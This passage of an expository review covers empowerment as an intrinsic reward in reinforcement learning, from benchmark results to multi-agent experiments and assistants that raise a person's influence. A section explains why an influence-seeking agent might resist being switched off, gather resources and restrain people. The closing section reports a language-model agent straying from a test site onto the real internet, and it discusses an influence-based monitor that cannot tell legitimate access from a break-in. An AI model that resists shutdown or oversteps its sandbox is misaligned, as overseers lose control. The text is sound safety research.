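Empowerment varies a great deal from state to state, so a fixed β could have almost no effect on the choice of action in one state and determine it in another. Kobayashi therefore divides the scores by their average. For example, three actions with scores of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have probabilities of about 19%, 31% and 51%, and multiplying all the scores by ten would not change these. A further parameter changes the shape of the exponential function, which adjusts the balance between exploring and pursuing the task. Because N stays the same, so does the computing time, which matters for a robot that has to react on schedule.

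In simulated walking tasks, the method improved performance and gave more balanced results across tasks than the alternatives. Because the task reward was present from the start, this is evidence that influence can help an agent explore while it learns a task, but not that influence prepares an agent for an unknown task. The method needs additional models, and Kobayashi acknowledges that errors in them may draw the agent towards actions with uncertain effects.

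### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

Influence also has to be compared with other intrinsic rewards. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) created a standard test for this, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*). It has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) with four tasks each. The agent first trains for 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then has 100,000 steps to learn a task, such as running or reaching for a target. A score of 100% means it performs as well as an agent trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

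The researchers tested eight methods, with ten runs each, using the same learning algorithm throughout. Three methods rewarded prediction error or uncertainty, two rewarded variety in the states visited, and three learned skills using mutual information. The best methods scored between 40% and 70%. As a group, the skill-learning methods scored lower than the other two groups, and none had the best average score on any task.

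Pretraining did not always help. When agents received the body's positions and speeds directly, starting from random weights worked about as well as most pretraining methods. Pretraining was more useful with camera images, probably because the agent could learn in advance how to interpret them. In half of the 18 comparisons, longer pretraining brought no improvement or made results worse.

The comparison is fair in the number of steps and the learning algorithm, but the way agents adapted may have put skill learning at a disadvantage. Every method continued training its network on the task, and Laskin and colleagues suggest that agents with skills may need a better way to use them.

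The comparison with random weights doesn't count the pretraining steps. For one task, 2.1 million steps including pretraining produced a worse result than 2 million steps of ordinary training. Pretraining makes more sense when the agent has several tasks to learn. All four tasks for one body take 2.4 million steps with pretraining, compared with 8 million for full training on each.

#### Later results

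*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores from camera images with a method that learns a model of the world. The environment hardly changes between pretraining and the tasks, so a model learned during pretraining stays accurate, which favours methods of this kind. The high scores are therefore not evidence for any particular intrinsic reward.

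More recently, Cho and colleagues used the benchmark to test AMPED, which combines rewards for exploring with a reward for distinguishable skills. AMPED had the best overall score, which they calculated from the middle half of the results. Its lead over five other methods was:

| Method | What it mainly rewards | AMPED's lead |
|---|---|---|
| APT | Variety of states | 9.7% |
| CIC | Variety of states, with skill codes | 15.0% |
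| BeCL | Mutual information between states reached by the same skill | 18.0% |
| CeSD | Variety and distinct skills | 20.9% |
| ComSD | Variety and distinct skills | 35.0% |

The second-best method, APT, learns no skills. It dates from 2021 but did better than three newer methods that reward distinct skills. AMPED did better than APT, though, so distinct skills may be useful when combined with a strong reward for exploring.

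Cho and colleagues also removed parts of AMPED one at a time. Without its novelty reward, the total score fell by 21% on the walker and 16% on the four-legged robot, and barely changed on the arm. Without the information reward, it fell by 6% on the walker, 2% on the four-legged robot and 17% on the arm. Influence seems to have contributed little to walking and more to reaching, where the agent has to bring the arm to a particular place.

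The main comparison is fair in most respects. All the methods had the same number of steps, and Cho and colleagues switched off AMPED's skill selector, which the other methods lack. Every method instead changed to a new random skill every 50 steps while learning the task. But for each body, the researchers separately chose the setting that balances AMPED's two objectives. They also left out METRA because an earlier study had found that it did no better than CeSD on this benchmark, so the ranking doesn't include one of the strongest methods for covering ground.

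#### Finding the right skill

AMPED's skill selector addresses a problem that the guarantee of Ji and colleagues leaves out. Their agent knows immediately which skill is best for the new reward, while a real agent has to find out. Cho and colleagues prove that this is easier when skills are more distinct. Let δ be the distance between the two most similar skills' state occupancies, and ε the distance from the ideal policy to the nearest skill. The number of example paths needed to identify that skill reliably is proportional to

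1 / (δ − 2ε)².

Doubling the margin δ − 2ε therefore cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter. But the examples must come from the ideal policy, which an agent facing a new task doesn't have. The margin must also be positive, so the agent needs a skill that is already close to the solution.

### What remains of the 2014 hypothesis

Salge and colleagues hypothesised that empowerment leads to behaviour that is useful for a range of goals. Ji and colleagues call their result a partial answer. In a finite world where rewards favour no state, influence guarantees some benefit to an agent that can pick its best skill. The hypothesis does not hold in general for continuous worlds, or for rewards that depend on particular things.

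The benchmark doesn't settle whether the hypothesis holds in practice, because its skill-learning methods maximise effective empowerment, while the hypothesis concerns potential empowerment. Schneider and colleagues tested potential empowerment, but only on grids with a known map. Garg and colleagues provided another test with an exploration bonus estimated from recorded data, and the results were mixed. The achievements of SEE's agent in Crafter are encouraging, but the choice of which variables to count helped the agent.

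A more direct test would add to the benchmark an agent that seeks potential empowerment, with the same number of steps as APT and no map or hand-picked variables. Each task would also have to start where pretraining had taken the agent, because starting from the usual position would remove the advantage of having found a better one.

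## When the environment contains other agents and people

A second agent can reduce the first one's influence by acting. If a neighbour moves the ten-way switch to a random setting half the time, the first agent gets only 0.90 bits from the switch, the same as if low energy made half its own presses random. Belikov suggests that this interference could be useful because it might drive an agent away from a toy it would otherwise never leave. The interference would not help if the agents divided the toys between them, or if the neighbour behaved so regularly that it added no uncertainty.

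An agent can even earn reward by playing with a neighbour that responds predictably. In Belikov's example, two agents take turns sending each other messages. Suppose each message is a single letter. The first agent sends a random letter and the second repeats it. The letter sent determines the reply, so the first agent earns log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits, the maximum for 26 options. The agents then swap roles, so each earns the maximum for every exchange it starts, even though the letters mean nothing.

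Repeating a letter brings no reward in itself, because the letter an agent received determines the one it sends. An agent that could get more reward from another action would therefore reply only if its partner would otherwise stop replying. Belikov adds that agents might refuse to reply if messages used energy. He argues from the formulas and has not run the example as an experiment.

### Linked pendulums and a flock

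Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend the Gaussian channel to several agents by treating everyone else's actions as noise. If an agent cares about a single number, such as an angle, its influence is

½ log₂(1 + V/(N + W)),

where V is the variance that its own pushes add to that number, W is the variance that the other agents' pushes add, and N is the sensor noise. With V = 3 and N = 1, an agent on its own has 1 bit of influence. If a neighbour's pushes add a variance of 2, it has half a bit.

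The best way for one agent to divide its power depends on how the others divide theirs. The method therefore runs water-filling for each agent in turn until none can gain by changing only its own division, which is a Nash equilibrium. Each agent then takes the action that would most increase its influence if the others did nothing in that step.

In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent tried to increase its influence over its own pendulum's angle. When one agent had a much stronger motor, it swung its pendulum up and held it there, while the tendon restrained the other pendulum. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could end up upright, although each agent then usually had less influence than a dominant agent would have. Shah and colleagues also had one agent act to increase the other's influence instead of its own. The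 other pendulum could then get upright even when its motor was too weak to lift it otherwise.

The second experiment used a standard physics model of flocking, in which 125 agents move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. Under these rules alone, the whole flock ended up moving in one direction, and each agent's influence over its own heading fell. When the agents steered to increase that influence, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100, Shah and colleagues made one agent the leader and had all the others act to increase its influence. The leader moved against the flock, and the rest lined up with one another.

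These patterns depend on what the agents are rewarded for. Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner had earlier rewarded simulated agents for the number of different views they could reach, and those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction. Seeking influence therefore doesn't make agents sociable or independent in general. Shah and colleagues also gave their agents the exact equations of motion and no task, so the experiments don't show whether any of this behaviour would be useful.

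### Rewarding influence over other agents

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for changing what others do. Agent k's influence reward is

c = Σ D_KL(p(aⱼ|aₖ,sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ|sⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the other agents j. The first distribution describes how agent j will act given what k has just done. The second averages over everything k might have done instead. If a neighbour would normally turn left or right with equal probability, but turns left 90% of the time after k's action, k earns 0.53 bits. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues added it to the ordinary reward from the game.

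They tested groups of five agents in two games in which selfish play harms the group. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back slowly if the agents pick too many. The group's total scores were:

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
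| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence predicted by each agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every form of influence beat the ordinary reward, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The scores come from the best settings found for each method, with five training runs. Jaques and colleagues also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer competitor raises the group's total.

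In Cleanup, one influential agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple. A neighbour could infer from its movements that there were apples outside the neighbour's own view, and it changed course. In a separate test, an agent could eat apples or first free another agent from a box. Freeing the other agent made it easier to influence, because a trapped agent can't respond to much. With the ordinary reward, the first agent never opened the box, but with the influence reward it did so in 88% of episodes.

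The message experiment avoided the pointless exchange in Belikov's example because listeners chose their actions only to earn points in the game, so they had no reason to react to a message unless it contained something useful. Across 100 training runs with different settings, agents influenced more by messages also earned more points, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues note that this may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, since a speaker that misleads its listeners loses its influence over them. They also acknowledge that an agent rewarded for influence through its actions could influence others harmfully, such as by getting in their way.

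### Why an influence-seeking agent might resist control

A switched-off agent can't affect anything, so its potential empowerment is 0, like that of the block-world agent after touching lava. An agent that maximises its own influence therefore has a reason to prevent someone from switching it off, if it can foresee this. It also has a reason to gather resources, as the agent in Crafter did, and to restrain people whose actions make its own less effective.

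Researchers have observed parts of this behaviour in simulations, where influence-seeking agents avoided lava, escaped a pursuer, collected materials and held down a weaker neighbour. None of those experiments included a person trying to switch the agent off, so resistance to human control is a prediction from the reward. The strength of the incentive to resist depends on the horizon and on which variables the designer counts as part of the environment state.

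Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make a broader argument about agents with ordinary rewards. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best reward an agent could obtain from there:

POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)].

V*_R(s) is the discounted reward that the best policy for the reward function R earns from state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of ½. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of ⅔, and with nine states to choose from, its power is 0.9. Power is close to the quantity J that Ji and colleagues used to measure how well skills prepare an agent for later tasks.

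The main theorem relies on swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can end up switched off forever or stay in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only six. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids being switched off. More generally, suppose the set of lasting outcomes available after one choice contains a copy of the set available after another. For every reward function that favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of matching states gives one that favours the larger set. So at least half of the swapped versions of any reward function favour the choice that leaves more outcomes open.

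Critics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador have argued that people who worry about machines seeking power are attributing human instincts to machines. The theorem is a good reply because it assumes nothing about instincts. But it does assume that the world has a finite number of states, the agent sees everything, its policy is optimal for its reward, and the required symmetry exists. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated worlds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a related theorem for policies within a fixed margin of optimal, but this doesn't describe which policies training produces.

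The word "most" is the weakest part of the argument, because the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately and usually try to choose good ones. A result that holds for most possible rewards may therefore not hold for most of the rewards people will use. Turner and colleagues raise this point, though they add that it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also leave open the question of when an agent that gains power takes it away from others.

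No theorem is needed to predict that an agent rewarded for its own influence will seek power, because power is its goal and not, as it would be for most agents, a means to some other goal.

### Raising a person's influence instead

One response is to have the machine maximise a person's influence. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed a replacement for Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics that combined three uses of empowerment, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high. Harming or trapping someone would reduce that person's influence, so the robot would have a reason to avoid it.

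Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, applied the idea to assistance. An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants, and it can guess wrong if its model of the person is wrong. Their assistant instead adds a measure of the person's empowerment to its reward. For example, it might open two closed doors without knowing which one the person wants to use. Because exact empowerment takes too long to compute, they used a substitute based on how varied the reachable final states are. They tested the method in simulations and with real people. It could not do better than an assistant that knew the person's goal.

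*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) estimates the person's influence with learned representations similar to those in contrastive successor features. In its grid test, a simulated person had to reach a goal while the assistant moved blocks out of the way. On layouts of moderate or high difficulty, the paper's assistant did much better than the one by Du and colleagues, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. Raising someone's influence can therefore work only if the estimate of that influence is good enough.

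#### People the assistant isn't helping

More influence for one person can mean less for another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager. They define the harm to a bystander as

D = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant),

where J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted. The bystander loses influence if D is positive. The reference is an assistant that acts at random.

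They tested this on five-by-five grids with walls and boxes, where a user and a bystander each walked to a series of goals. Some assistants learned to increase the user's influence over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. With 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant, the bystander lost influence in the following shares:

| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's influence | Inferring the user's goal |
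|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These percentages include any loss, however small, so an assistant that helped and harmed bystanders equally often would score about 50%. Only the 96% is far above that. In the last row, the random reference presumably froze the bystander now and then, which would make an assistant that never did so look good by comparison.

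In one case, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant left a bystander shut in a corner because the user's goals never appeared there. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that calculated the user's influence already assumed that the bystander moved randomly, so it had less to gain from freezing one.

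As a remedy, they trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's influence. In 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this increased the bystander's influence, and it made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The designer also has to decide how much each person's influence should count, and an assistant in a crowded place would have to know what actions are available to everyone there.

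#### Influence that doesn't help people reach their goals

Even with only one person present, more influence may not help. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* compares empowerment with a measure that Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham based on goals. For each goal g on a list, they estimate the probability C(g) that the person would reach it by trying, and combine the results as

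log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where a larger exponent ζ gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. A person who is certain to reach any of four goals scores 2 bits.

Suppose a robot can set up a person's control panel in one of two ways. The first lets the person flip one of seven toggles at each step, or do nothing, but none of the toggles affects any of the person's four possible goals. Over three steps there are 8³ possible histories, so the person's empowerment is 9 bits. The second locks the toggles and lets the person go to any of the four goals and stay there. The person can go to a goal at any of the three steps, or go nowhere, which gives 13 possible histories and an empowerment of 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the first setup, even though it gives the person no way to reach a goal.

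Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the controls do what the person expects. Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons, each of which delivers the drink on its label 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. The mutual information between the person's choice and the result is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, it is still 0.9 bits, but a person who trusts the labels never gets the right drink.

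The paper proves that a person who is likely to reach each of several distinct goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but that no amount of empowerment guarantees they can reach any goal. Even in simulations of 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal and the labels were correct, the correlation between empowerment and the minimum implied by the person's capabilities was only 0.58 when states were ranked within each environment.

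The goal-based measure better indicates whether a person can get what they want, but someone has to list the goals and model how the person would pursue them. The researchers don't claim that either measure is safe to maximise. A robot might be able to manipulate the list of goals.

### Measuring language-model agents

Researchers can also measure an agent's influence without rewarding the agent for it, which gives the agent no incentive to seek more. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner do this for agents that read and write text. They wanted a measure of general ability that doesn't require people to write a large set of test tasks.

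EELMA uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. It then trains two scores with InfoNCE. One measures how well a later observation fits the current observation and action together, and the other measures how well it fits the current observation alone. EELMA estimates effective empowerment as the average difference between the two scores. Although InfoNCE gives lower bounds on mutual information, the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound, and individual estimates can be negative.

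On text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, EELMA's estimates correlated with directly calculated values at 0.80 to 0.94. When the researchers randomly reworded the observations on the grid, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits because it treated each wording as a new state, while EELMA's error was 0.05 bits. Agents that reasoned in writing before acting had more influence than agents that didn't (0.19 bits compared with 0.01 on the grid).

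The researchers then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena. On three of its four sites, influence and task reward had correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. This is encouraging, but the correlations are based on very few models. On the shopping site the two had no clear relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. Across all the sites the correlation was only 0.39, though measures of how much the agents' behaviour varied had correlations of 0.16 or less.

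Some high scores had nothing to do with ability. One model often left the test version of Reddit for the real internet, where it reached many different pages and failed its tasks. On a customer-service benchmark, influence rose with model size for airline tasks but fell for retail tasks, where all three models nearly always failed. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid commands, and each kind produced its own error message, so the models had real influence over something useless, as with the ten-way switch.

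EELMA may be more useful for finding important moments in an agent's behaviour. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner removed the automatic log-in from a shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one earlier step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid log-in details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09, although logging in earned no reward. A monitor could use jumps in the score to notice when an agent gains access to something new, without a list of everything it might access. But the agent in this test needed to log in to do its job, and the score would have been just as high if it had been breaking in.
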